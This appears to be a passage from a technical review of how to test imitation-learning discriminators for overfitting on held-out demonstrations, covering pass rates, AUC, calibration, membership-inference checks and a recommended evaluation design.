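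In the *KlaskTron-IL* test of peg-to-ball distance, the discriminator's scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52, so nearly every position would pass, even those with the peg far from the ball.

When a score is exactly 0.5, the result depends on whether the rule includes the threshold. Wang and colleagues pass a sample if its score is at least 0.5. The GAIL code in Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library, counts an expert sample as correctly classified only if its logit is above 0 (a score above 0.5). If the policy matched the expert and the discriminator were optimal, every score would be 0.5, so the pass rate would be 100% under Wang and colleagues' rule and 0% under Tianshou's. Tianshou's code would also count every policy sample as misclassified, because it requires their logits to be below 0.

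Neither rule gives a pass rate of 50% here, although 50% is the figure usually associated with a perfect policy. A score of 0.5 on every sample does not produce that pass rate. Half the scores would have to fall on each side of the cut-off, for instance because of random errors in a trained network. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but the example shows that the pass rate is least stable when training has succeeded.

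The balance of the training data also moves the cut-off. In the normal example with δ = 1, training on nine policy samples for every expert sample reduces the expert's pass rate from 69.1% to 4.5%. Training on nine expert samples for every policy sample raises it to 99.7%, but also raises the policy's pass rate to 95.5%. The order of the samples, and therefore the information in the scores, is the same in all three cases. Xu and Denil's η has a comparable effect. In their robot-lifting task, low values made the discriminator treat nearly everything as failure, and high values made it treat nearly everything as success.

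Moving the cut-off to the share of expert samples in the training data, which is 0.1 in the first case, corrects for a known imbalance. Calibration errors are harder to correct because their size is usually unknown. A discriminator is well calibrated if, among balanced samples with a score of 0.7, 70% come from the expert. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number spoils the calibration but leaves the pass rate unchanged, since no logit changes sign. Adding a constant changes the pass rate, and the size of the change depends on how good the policy is. The next table shows the expert's pass rate in the normal example after every logit shifts by 0.2 in either direction, which would move a score of 0.50 to about 0.55 or 0.45.

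| Policy's distance δ | Logits lowered by 0.2 | No shift | Logits raised by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| 0.2 | 18.4% | 54.0% | 86.4% |

The shift hardly matters when the policy is poor, because most logits are far from zero. When the policy is good, most logits are close to zero, and the same small shift moves the pass rate by more than 30 points in either direction. Li and colleagues use the mean score of the real demonstrations as a moving threshold, which would cancel such a shift. But if the scores are roughly symmetric around their mean, about half of those demonstrations will always pass, however well the discriminator recognises the expert.

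### When a pass rate is still informative

A low pass rate is strong evidence of a fault in the discriminator when the expert and the policy are easy to tell apart. A perfect discriminator's expert pass rate cannot be lower than the total variation distance (TV) between the two, so if TV is 0.9, a rate of 70% must come from an imperfect discriminator. TV is unknown in practice, but a second classifier can give a lower bound through Michel and Näf's inequality. If that classifier passes 95% of fresh expert samples and 5% of fresh policy samples, TV is at least about 0.9. The discriminator under test should then pass at least about 90% of the expert's samples, if its training data were balanced. This check is most useful early in training, because it excludes almost no pass rates later, when TV is small.

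The gap between a discriminator's pass rates on training and new demonstrations is more informative than either rate alone. The policy cannot explain the gap, because both rates are for the same discriminator and policy. Some of the gap may still be due to chance, especially with few trajectories. Equal pass rates are weaker evidence about generalisation, because scores can be much lower on new demonstrations and still be above 0.5.

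The pass rate is the right quantity to measure if a system acts on the threshold. Ablett and colleagues' robot stops after repeated scores below 0.5, so the frequency of these repeated low scores in successful demonstrations is its false-alarm rate. Xu and Denil also describe a method that learns rewards from examples with known rewards and uses a discriminator to judge where the learned rewards are reliable. It keeps the reward if the discriminator's score exceeds 0.5 and sets it to zero otherwise. The share of reliable states that score 0.5 or below is therefore the share that wrongly loses its reward. GAIL, AIRL and DiffAIL do not apply a threshold, because they compute the reward from the score itself.

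## Better measures and a sounder test design

A pass rate records only whether each score is above or below 0.5. Measures that use the full score can show whether the discriminator recognises unseen expert behaviour, by comparing held-out demonstrations with policy samples, and whether it has memorised the training set, by comparing held-out demonstrations with training demonstrations. A sound test needs both comparisons because a discriminator can do well on one and badly on the other.

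### Held-out demonstrations against policy samples

The ROC curve plots the expert's pass rate against the policy's pass rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen expert sample scores higher than a randomly chosen policy sample, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and a discriminator that gives every sample the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

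The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. In the normal example with the policy at distance 1, the AUC is 0.760 whether the training data are balanced or contain nine policy samples for every expert sample.

The AUC does not measure how large the differences between scores are. In the peg-to-ball test of *KlaskTron-IL*, for example, the ranking was perfect even though the scores barely differed. The AUC also gives little weight to rare behaviour. A manoeuvre might make up 1% of the expert's samples and never appear in the policy's. If the discriminator recognises that manoeuvre perfectly but cannot tell the other expert samples from the policy's, the AUC is only 0.505.

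Held-out log loss is the discriminator's cross-entropy training loss, computed on held-out expert samples and fresh policy samples, with the two groups weighted equally. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693. Log loss depends on the size of a mistake as well as its direction, so an expert sample scored 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2. A few such samples can dominate the mean, so it helps to look separately at the mean loss on expert samples and at how those losses are distributed.

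A high log loss can come from calibration error or refinement error, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates mathematically. Calibration error is the loss that arises because the scores are wrong as probabilities. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the scores, either because samples that should be told apart have received the same score or because the two classes overlap. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error as the amount of loss that recalibration removes.

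Tripling every logit of the perfect discriminator from the normal example at distance 1 leaves the pass rate at 69.1% and the AUC at 0.760, but it raises the log loss from 0.582 to 0.771, which is worse than guessing. The whole increase is calibration error, and dividing the logits by three removes it. Tripling the logits would also triple AIRL's rewards.

*Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses held-out data to show that a GAN's discriminator is miscalibrated, then corrects its scores. The correction fits a curve that maps raw scores to probabilities, using a reserved set (for example, 10% of the training data) with equal numbers of real and generated samples. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a discriminator can tell real samples from generated ones, because a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on balanced data.

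### A fixed reference for a changing policy

AUC and log loss don't require an arbitrary cut-off, but they still depend on the policy. In the normal example, an optimal discriminator has an AUC of Φ(δ/√2). Each discriminator in the next table is optimal for the policy it was trained against.

| Policy's distance δ | AUC against that policy | Log loss against that policy | AUC against a fixed policy at distance 2 |
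|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.356 | 0.921 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.582 | 0.921 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.688 | 0.921 |

The AUC falls towards 0.5 and the log loss rises towards 0.693 because the policy improves. The last column removes this effect by comparing all three discriminators on the same non-expert data. Each gives higher scores to smaller values of *x*, so all three rank the samples identically.

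The shared reference could be a pool of trajectories from saved policy checkpoints, or a set of failed attempts such as the held-out failures that Xu and Denil used. To compare GAIL with DiffAIL, the pool should draw equally from both methods' policies, since each discriminator has learned about its own policy's mistakes. The trajectories should be new runs of those checkpoints, because a discriminator may have memorised the policy samples in its replay buffer. The pool also needs some fairly good behaviour, because nearly every discriminator will have an AUC close to 1 if the pool contains only falls and collisions.

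Log loss is less useful on a fixed pool, because the discriminator's probabilities are meant to be calibrated only for its current policy. Even the AUC can mislead. Suppose the current policy errs slightly in the opposite direction, at −0.2. Its perfect discriminator gives higher scores to *larger* values of *x*, and its AUC against the fixed policy at distance 2 is 0.079. This discriminator has specialised in the current policy's mistakes, without memorising anything, and would reward a return to the old ones. Its AUC against the current policy would still be 0.556, as before, so both figures are needed to detect the problem.

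### The gap between training and held-out demonstrations

The most direct measure of overfitting is the mean logit on the training demonstrations minus the mean logit on held-out ones. As with pass rates, this gap cannot be due to the policy. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition for GANs, which uses D or log D. Logits are better here because D flattens near 1. Logits of 8 and 4 correspond to D scores of 0.9997 and 0.982, so a large difference in confidence almost disappears.

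The size of a logit gap is hard to interpret, since tripling all the logits triples the gap. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, divide it by the distance between training and generated samples. With policy samples in place of generated ones, and *h* for the logit, their measure is

r_v = (E[h_train] − E[h_held-out]) / (E[h_train] − E[h_policy])

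An r_v of 0 means the discriminator gives held-out demonstrations the same mean logit as training demonstrations, and an r_v of 1 means it gives them the same mean logit as the policy's samples. If the mean logits are 2.0 for training demonstrations, 0.5 for held-out ones and −1.0 for the policy, r_v is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5, because the held-out mean is halfway between the other two. Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive number does not change r_v.

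The next table compares two discriminators whose logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every group.

| | Discriminator A | Discriminator B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, training demonstrations | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Mean logit, held-out demonstrations | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean logit, policy | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Held-out pass rate | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| AUC, held-out against policy | 0.921 | 0.921 |
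| r_v | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| AUC, training against held-out | 0.556 | 0.998 |

A test that used only held-out demonstrations and policy samples would give A and B the same score. But at the mean logits, A's GAIL reward is 1.46 for training demonstrations and 1.31 for held-out ones, while B's is 5.01 and 1.31. B would therefore push a policy much harder towards its training demonstrations.

r_v can mislead when the policy matches the expert, because its denominator, the difference in mean logit between training demonstrations and policy samples, can then be close to zero. In this case, fresh policy samples and held-out demonstrations follow the same distribution, so the discriminator must give them the same mean logit. If that mean is 0.00 and the training demonstrations average 0.02, r_v is 1, which Karras and colleagues interpret as complete overfitting, although the gap is negligible. If there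 is no gap, r_v is 0/0. A report of r_v should therefore include the mean logits for training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations and policy samples.

Karras and colleagues also define a measure that needs no held-out data:

r_t = E[sign(h_train)]

The sign is +1 for a positive logit and −1 for a negative one, so r_t is twice the training pass rate minus 1. They used r_t to decide how strongly to distort the images shown to the discriminator, and aimed for 0.6, which is a training pass rate of 80%. r_t has the same faults as any pass rate when used to measure overfitting in imitation learning. For the policy at distance 2 in the normal example, a perfect discriminator passes 84.1% of expert samples, which gives an r_t of 0.68 without any memorisation. A rising r_t is a useful warning during a run, but only held-out data can show whether overfitting or a poor policy is the cause.

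### Memorisation as membership inference

The AUC for distinguishing training demonstrations from held-out ones is the probability that a random training sample scores higher than a random held-out sample. An AUC of 0.5 shows no sign of memorisation, while an AUC near 1 means the scores separate the two sets almost perfectly.

Privacy researchers use the same comparison in membership inference, where an attacker tries to identify which records a model was trained on. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) attacked GANs by ranking candidate images by the discriminator's score and naming the top *n* as the training set, where *n* is the set's known size. With direct access to the discriminator, the attack could identify the training images with 100% success. They call it an excellent indicator of overfitting. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative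 Music* (2025), the discriminator may reveal its training data even when the generator generalises well. Likewise, a policy with an expert-level return may have a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations.

Membership inference can also detect memorisation that the mean gap understates. Shateri and colleagues trained three GANs on 10% of a set of handwritten digits, so random guessing would correctly identify 10% of the training images. The gap is measured in the discriminator's output, D, rather than in logits.

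| Discriminator | Mean gap in D | Attack accuracy | Overlap of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 60.4% | 0.50 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 54.4% | 0.66 |
| Mild | 0.03 | 31.9% | 0.86 |

The gap shrank to about a twentieth of its original size, but the attack still did three times as well as chance. A small difference in means is easy to detect if the scores within each group vary even less. The last column is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which Shateri and colleagues recommend instead of the gap. It is ∫√(p_train · p_held-out), where p_train and p_held-out are the distributions of scores, and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions.

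An AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the two distributions are equal. The AUC is a rescaled version of the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney rank statistic. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared several tests on a normal and a heavier-tailed distribution with the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because both distributions give the same average rank. A discriminator could similarly score most held-out demonstrations slightly higher than training demonstrations and a few extremely low, and still have an AUC of 0.5.

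In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues object to the AUC because it averages over all cut-offs. An attack that identifies 0.1% of the training set with certainty and guesses about the rest is a serious privacy breach, but its AUC is barely above 0.5. They recommend reporting how many training members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. *LeakBoost* (2026) follows this practice and treats the AUC as supplementary.

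In imitation learning, the low end of the score range may matter more than the high end. One simple attack in Carlini and colleagues' experiments was correct for about 60% of images overall. It was correct for only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training members, but for all of the 1% it rated least likely. A discriminator with this pattern would score some unseen expert behaviour much lower than anything in the training set, and a policy that reproduced that behaviour would lose reward. One check is to find the score that 1% of training samples fall below and measure the share of held-out samples below it. Without memorisation, that share should also be about 1%.

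All these comparisons assume that the two groups differ only in membership in the training set. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight published data sets that violate this assumption in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Classifiers without access to the trained model distinguished members from non-members better than the published attacks did. The same error is easy to make with demonstrations. If an operator's first four recordings become the training set and the later ones are held out, the scores may differ because the operator improved with practice.

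### From discriminator scores to two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe how to run one with a classifier: pool and shuffle the two sets, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are equal, the accuracy should be close to 50%. An imitation discriminator is already trained to distinguish expert samples from policy samples, so measuring its accuracy on held-out samples of each kind tests whether the expert and policy differ. A second two-sample test compares the discriminator's scores on training and held-out demonstrations, using one score per sample instead of a whole state-action pair.

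Neither test shows whether the policy copies the training demonstrations. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a nearest-neighbour classifier to answer the equivalent question about images. Given equal numbers of real and generated samples, the classifier labels each sample as real or generated to match its closest neighbour. Its accuracy is about 50% if the distributions match and lower if the generator copies the training data, reaching 0% if the generator reproduces every sample exactly. With demonstrations, the closest neighbour of a pair is usually the next time step of the same trajectory, which would raise the accuracy and hide the copying. The search should therefore exclude neighbours from the same trajectory.

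### What 36,000 pairs are worth

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test assumes independent samples, but the 36,000 held-out pairs in the DiffAIL test are not independent because they come from only 36 trajectories. If they were independent, the accuracy of pure guessing would have a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.26 percentage points for n = 36,000, and an accuracy of 51% would be strong evidence of a difference.

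Let *T* be the number of steps per trajectory, *N* the total number of pairs, and ρ the average correlation between the scores of two steps in the same trajectory. Correlation multiplies the variance of the overall mean by 1 + (T − 1)ρ, so the effective number of independent observations is

N_eff = N / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 steps and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 36,000 pairs are equivalent to about 360 independent ones. The standard deviation of a guessing classifier's accuracy is then 2.6 points, so 51% is no evidence that a classifier does better than guessing. Making each trajectory twice as long would add the equivalent of only one or two independent pairs, whereas recording twice as many trajectories would double the equivalent number.

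The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues do not report the correlation. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard error of GAIL's 81.7% pass rate on Ant is 2.0 points rather than 0.2. Even the smallest difference between GAIL and DiffAIL, 5.6 points on Walker2d, would still be about three standard errors. But the calculation accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of held-out trajectories, not from the choice of the four training trajectories.

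Correlation between the steps of a trajectory can also help to detect memorisation. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) treat the whole trajectory as the data point and try to infer which trajectories a policy was trained on from its behaviour. Their accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for groups, but was lower when they disrupted the order of the steps.

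Averaging the logits over each trajectory makes a small difference easier to see. Suppose training logits are on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than held-out ones. The AUC for single pairs is then 0.556. With the same correlation of 0.1, the mean over a 1,000-step trajectory has about a third of the standard deviation of a single logit, so the AUC for trajectory means is 0.67.

### A recommended design

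Imitation learning has no established standard for testing a discriminator on held-out demonstrations. The design recommended below is based on the properties of the measures and on practice in related fields.

1. **Assign whole trajectories at random.** Lopez-Paz and Oquab's random shuffle suits independent samples, but splitting demonstrations by time step would put step 500 in the training set and the nearly identical step 501 in the test set. A discriminator that had memorised the trajectory would then appear to generalise. Altered copies must stay with their originals. *KlaskTron-IL* includes 111 human episodes and expands them to 444 by mirroring the board, so a careless split could train on an episode and test on its mirror image.

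2. **Keep held-out demonstrations out of the entire run.** They should not influence the policy, the scaling of the inputs or the choice of settings. Anyone who uses them to choose a checkpoint needs another untouched set for the final result.

3. **Score four groups with the same discriminator.** These are the training demonstrations, the held-out demonstrations, fresh trajectories from the current policy, and the fixed pool. For a diffusion discriminator, every group should use the same noise levels, the same number of noise draws and the same rule for combining them.

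4. **Record the results at every saved checkpoint.** The policy and the discriminator both change throughout training. The record should contain the mean logits and r_v, both kinds of AUC, the held-out log loss and the calibration error. Pass rates for all four groups would allow comparison with DiffAIL.

5. **Test other experts and changed conditions separately.** Only new demonstrations from the same expert under the same conditions can measure memorisation. Other sources can reveal faults that all of one expert's recordings share. In *KlaskTron-IL*'s human data, the researchers calculated each action from the change in position, so the actions almost repeat the velocities in the state. A discriminator could recognise the human data by this artefact and pass every held-out episode.

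6. **Draw new training demonstrations for each seed.** Karras and colleagues randomise the training subset as well as the network's starting weights in each run, so the spread between their runs reflects both.

7. **Compute intervals over runs and trajectories.** A hierarchical bootstrap does this by repeatedly drawing runs with replacement, then drawing trajectories with replacement within each run, and recalculating the result. It should never resample individual time steps.

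Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, provide a good example of several of these steps, although they evaluate robot policies rather than discriminators. They ranked 12 checkpoints per training run using three kinds of successful trajectory, with ten seeds on each of eight simulated tasks, and computed confidence intervals by resampling tasks and then seeds. The average rank correlation between the usual validation loss and success was 0.52 on held-out demonstrations, −0.10 on successful runs of another policy, and −0.47 on noisy versions of such runs. Averaging over the three sources would have hidden this reversal. Even with 80 training runs, the 95% interval around 0.52 ran from 0.01 to 0.93, so a result from a few seeds on one task should be treated as weak evidence.

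### When only a few demonstrations exist

Karras and colleagues point out that a validation set is a drawback when training data are already scarce. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) makes the same criticism of classifier tests that split the data. On benchmarks, withholding demonstrations often loses nothing, because most of the recorded trajectories would otherwise go unused. On a real robot, each withheld demonstration could have improved the policy. Kim and colleagues nevertheless kept 30 task-specific demonstrations for validation on each real-robot task and trained on only 20.

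Cross-validation uses every demonstration for both training and testing. With four demonstrations, a researcher trains four discriminators, each on three trajectories, and tests each on the one left out. Every fold needs its own policy, because a policy trained with all four demonstrations would carry information about the held-out one into the discriminator's training data. Five seeds would therefore require 20 complete training runs. The folds' logits may be on different scales, so the researcher should calculate r_v and the AUCs within each fold before averaging.

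Cross-validation also corrects for differences in difficulty. Carlini and colleagues observed that some samples are easier to fit than others, and their attack compares models trained with a sample against models trained without it. In four-fold cross-validation, three discriminators train on a given trajectory and one does not. Comparing the four discriminators' scores for that trajectory, each relative to a common reference pool, shows whether the three memorised it or it is just an unusual demonstration.

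The statistical evidence will still be weak. A permutation test measures how often a random relabelling of the trajectories would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Three training trajectories and one held-out trajectory can be labelled in only four ways, compared with 91,390 for 4 training and 36 held-out trajectories, so the p-value of a single fold cannot be lower than 0.25. The discriminator in each fold also trains on a quarter less data than the final one, which probably makes overfitting look somewhat worse than it will be.

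A researcher with only one demonstration cannot split the data by trajectory. Training on the first half and testing on the second would mix the effect of memorisation with the difference between the start and the end of the task. The researcher can still monitor r_t and the scores on the fixed pool, but needs at least one more demonstration to measure generalisation.

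## How overfitting to the training demonstrations appears during training

When a discriminator overfits, its scores for the training demonstrations stay high while its scores for held-out demonstrations fall towards those of the policy's samples. Held-out scores also fall when the policy improves, so a fall alone doesn't show overfitting. Once the policy matches the expert, a perfect discriminator gives all three groups the same score, about 0.5, whereas an overfitted one still scores the training demonstrations well above the other two.

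*Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts* (Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris, 2021) describes three ways in which a discriminator's training can end. In the paper, one network outlines structures such as the chambers of the heart on medical scans, and a discriminator judges whether each outline looks like one drawn by a specialist. In the best case, the discriminator gives every realistic outline a score midway between real and fake, and still recognises unrealistic ones. In the second case, it gives that middle score to every input, because it has lost the ability to detect bad outlines now that it no longer sees them in training. In the third, it memorises the real outlines and calls everything else fake. The real outlines are easy to memorise because they stay the same from the start of training, while the other network's output keeps changing.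 Expert demonstrations also stay the same throughout training, so they are easy to memorise too.

The next table applies these outcomes to imitation learning and adds the early stage of training for comparison.

| Stage or outcome | Training demonstrations | Held-out demonstrations | Current policy | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training, poor policy | high | high | low | low |
| Good policy, sound discriminator | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | low |
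| Good policy, failures forgotten | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Good policy, demonstrations memorised | high | low | low | low |

The total loss on held-out data can be the same for a sound discriminator and one that has memorised its training data. In Valvano and colleagues' example, the sound discriminator had losses of 1 on real outlines and 1 on fake ones, while the memorising discriminator had losses of 2 and 0. (Their squared loss would give 4 rather than 2 for a real outline labelled fake, so the exact match may be particular to their runs.) The same can happen with GAIL's loss. A discriminator that scores everything at 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.693. One that scores every held-out demonstration at 0.25 and every policy sample near 0 has losses of 1.386 and about 0, which also average 0.693. Plotting the expert and policy losses separately avoids the problem.

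The discriminator tends to memorise the demonstrations late in training, because at first it can tell them from the policy's attempts by whether the task succeeds. The incidental details described in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* become useful to it only once the policy succeeds too.

Near-perfect separation of expert and policy samples early in training is weak evidence of overfitting. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examines adversarial motion priors, a method that trains simulated characters to move like recorded motion clips. The discriminator very quickly learned to give every policy sample a score of 0. The policy then gets no useful reward, but its movements at that stage really are unlike the expert's, so the discriminator might still have given new expert clips high scores.

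### Unseen expert play in two video games

Tucker and colleagues trained a version of AIRL on two games, Catcher and Enduro. In Catcher, the player moves a paddle under falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss. Enduro is an Atari racing game with bends, collisions and scenery that changes colour over time. After the usual preprocessing, one Atari state contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. A state in Humanoid, one of the hardest simulated robot tasks, contains 376.

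The demonstrations were eight trajectories from an expert policy trained on the game's true score. The false positive rate is again the share of unseen expert samples that the discriminator attributed to the imitating policy. Tucker and colleagues compared two changes to the discriminator's training:

- **Encoded input.** Instead of raw images, the discriminator received a short list of numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The autoencoder learned from frames of random play. The policy always saw the raw images.
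- **A larger dataset.** The original AIRL code trains the discriminator on the policy's latest run, here 1,024 steps, and an equal number of expert samples. Tucker and colleagues used the policy's last *k* runs instead. "Larger" therefore refers to the samples available for each round of discriminator training. The number of demonstrations stayed at eight.

The two changes had different effects on the false positive rate and on how well the policy played.

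| Game | Change | False positive rate | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | Larger dataset | Much lower | Greatest improvement of any change |
| Catcher | Encoded input | Lower with small datasets, little effect with large ones | No benefit |
| Enduro | Larger dataset | Much lower | Rose from zero to some points |
| Enduro | Encoded input | Substantially lower | Less effect than dataset size |

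On Enduro, the encoding reduced the rate so much that a discriminator trained on 1,024 encoded frames did better than one trained on the largest set of raw images (given as 16,834 frames, probably a misprint for 16,384, or 16 runs of 1,024). Yet dataset size mattered more for the policy. The best Catcher policies played about as well as the expert. The Enduro policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and they scored far below the expert's score of more than 400.

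Tucker and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset has benefits that the false positive rate does not capture. One may be that the reward changed less often, since they collected *k* runs by training the policy *k* times for each round of discriminator training. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume a fixed reward, so the policy may have learned better because the reward stayed the same for longer. The discriminator also had fewer rounds of training in which to memorise the eight demonstrations. Tucker and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset separately from how often they trained the discriminator, so the fall in the false positive rate may be partly due to the less frequent training rather than the extra samples.

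Tucker and colleagues also give no comparable rate for the eight training demonstrations, so the false positive rate could partly reflect the quality of the policy. On Catcher, though, policy quality probably doesn't explain the effect of dataset size. A better policy usually makes expert samples harder to recognise, which should raise the false positive rate if it starts below 50%. But the larger dataset produced a better policy and a lower rate, which fits a reduction in overfitting. Tucker and colleagues conclude that larger datasets reduce the problem without eliminating it.

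### Four data sources in one robot-lifting run

Xu and Denil provide the clearest record of overfitting in an imitation discriminator because they tracked training and held-out demonstrations side by side. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray of four randomly placed objects. The discriminator received only camera images, without the arm's actions, while the policy received a compact state description from the simulator. An expert policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations.

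Throughout training, Xu and Denil recorded the share of states that the discriminator classified as successful in four datasets: the training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations, held-out failures, and policy samples from the replay buffer. Only the policy samples changed during the run, so any change in the other three shares came from changes in the discriminator. They repeated the run five times and plotted the averages.

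GAIL's discriminator continued to pass the training demonstrations, but its pass rate on held-out demonstrations fell as the policy learned. A general drop in its scores should have lowered the pass rate on the training demonstrations too. Xu and Denil's variant, which treats policy samples as unlabelled instead of negative, passed 100% of both the training and the held-out demonstrations throughout. Both discriminators passed almost none of the held-out failures, so the variant did not reach 100% by accepting everything.

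The share of the policy's samples that the variant passed also grew, then levelled off near 50%. This is weaker evidence that it judged them correctly, because Xu and Denil had set the assumed share of successes to 0.5, and the training objective encourages the discriminator to pass about that share.

The cut-off at 0.5 probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. If half of the replay buffer looks like expert behaviour and the other half is obvious failures, GAIL's ideal score for expert behaviour is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, while the variant's is 1. Both ideal discriminators would pass every demonstration, so GAIL's falling pass rate does reflect an error. But a demonstration fails if GAIL's logit is only 0.7 below its ideal value, while the variant's logit can fall much further before that happens. The mean logits for training and held-out demonstrations would show how much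 of the difference is due to this margin.

The GAIL discriminator in this comparison overfitted even though it was heavily regularised. Xu and Denil randomly cropped and flipped its input images, changed their colours and added noise, and they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Without these measures, GAIL overfitted severely from the beginning and its policy did not learn to lift the object. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, they report that the regularised discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million environment steps, even with 200 demonstrations. On a simulated two-legged walker, all the methods, including GAIL without regularisation, came close to the expert's performance. Overfitting evidently does not begin at a standard point in training.

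A fall in the policy's return can be another sign of overfitting. Xu and Denil also used the policy's states as negative examples when training the discriminator that filters out unreliable rewards. On the lifting task, the policy improved at first and then gradually got worse, which they attribute to the discriminator overfitting its positive examples. Other faults can produce the same rise and fall, so the return can't replace held-out scores.

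### Memorisation in image GANs

Image researchers have documented the effect more thoroughly, partly because they have large collections of real images held out from training to test on. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Its discriminator correctly classified over 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of the validation images. The result was similar whichever regularisation method they used.

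In Brock and colleagues' experiment, the discriminator probably scored unseen photographs higher than generated images on average, although far lower than the training photographs. They report that its training loss approached zero, so it must have rejected nearly all of the generated images, whereas it passed about half of the unseen photographs. They describe the validation result as no better than random guessing, which would be true if the discriminator had also passed about half of the generated images.

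"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis", the BigGAN paper, does not treat the discriminator's memorisation of its training data as a defect. According to the paper, the discriminator's role is to distil that data into a useful signal for the generator, and it does not need to generalise. BigGAN's results support this view up to a point, since the model raised the best Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, from 52.5 to 166.5 even though its discriminator had memorised the training set.

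However, BigGAN's training eventually collapsed, and Brock and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain some of the irregularities they saw in the discriminator's weights. Once the discriminator confidently classifies every training image as real, those images hardly affect its updates, while generated images continue to push its scores down. Eventually many real images are misclassified at once, which causes a large correction. If this also happens in imitation learning, the pass rate on training demonstrations would stay near 100% for long periods, with occasional brief drops.

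The gap between the discriminator's training and validation accuracy can keep growing throughout a run. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) reports this for BigGAN even when trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, which contains small images in ten categories. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still lists the discriminator's tendency to memorise as a fundamental challenge.

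Karras and colleagues trained a generator of human faces on subsets of a 70,000-image collection. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. All the runs began in the same way, with the distance falling, but at some point it began to rise. This happened earlier when there were fewer training images.

The discriminator's logits for real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart on either side of zero, although in theory they should converge as the generator improves. Image quality began to decline at about the time the overlap disappeared. Meanwhile, accuracy on validation images fell, and the discriminator scored them more and more like generated images. This moved r_v, which measures where the held-out mean lies between the training mean (0) and the generated mean (1), from near 0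 towards 1.

Karras and colleagues also found that the gradients the generator received became very simple over time, because the discriminator had begun to rely on a handful of features. The generator could match those features and produce otherwise nonsensical images without penalty. The equivalent in imitation learning would be a policy that earns high reward for matching a few details of the demonstrations while the rest of its behaviour deteriorates.

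BigGAN's success is compatible with the declining quality in these face experiments because ImageNet is far larger than the face collection. A discriminator that has memorised a million varied photographs may still give useful feedback on most generated images, but a few thousand faces leave large gaps between training examples. Imitation learning, with its few trajectories, seems closer to the face experiments, although a short demonstration of a repetitive task may leave fewer gaps than a small set of photographs.

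### Why GAIL did fairly well in the DiffAIL test

Given these results, the pass rates of 82% to 91% that Wang and colleagues found for GAIL's discriminator look surprisingly good, but several differences between the experiments could explain them.

One possible explanation is the size of the input. On Walker2d, a state-action pair has 23 numbers, most of which matter for walking. A camera image has thousands, and Xu and Denil note that a discriminator can use artefacts such as lighting to separate expert from policy. The Enduro result is the best evidence for this explanation, because the encoding reduced the false positive rate while the game and the demonstrations stayed the same. But input size cannot explain everything, because HalfCheetah's pairs also have 23 numbers, and GAIL's pass rate there was 83.8%, compared with 90.5% on Walker2d.

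Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the similarity of trajectories from a single trained policy. That does not fully explain it, since Tucker and colleagues also took their training and test trajectories from a single policy and still found overfitting. The difference probably depends on how much the situations vary. Four trajectories of a repetitive stride can cover most of what the other 36 contain. In the lifting task, the objects start in different places each time, and in Enduro the traffic and scenery change, so new demonstrations contain images unlike any in the training set.

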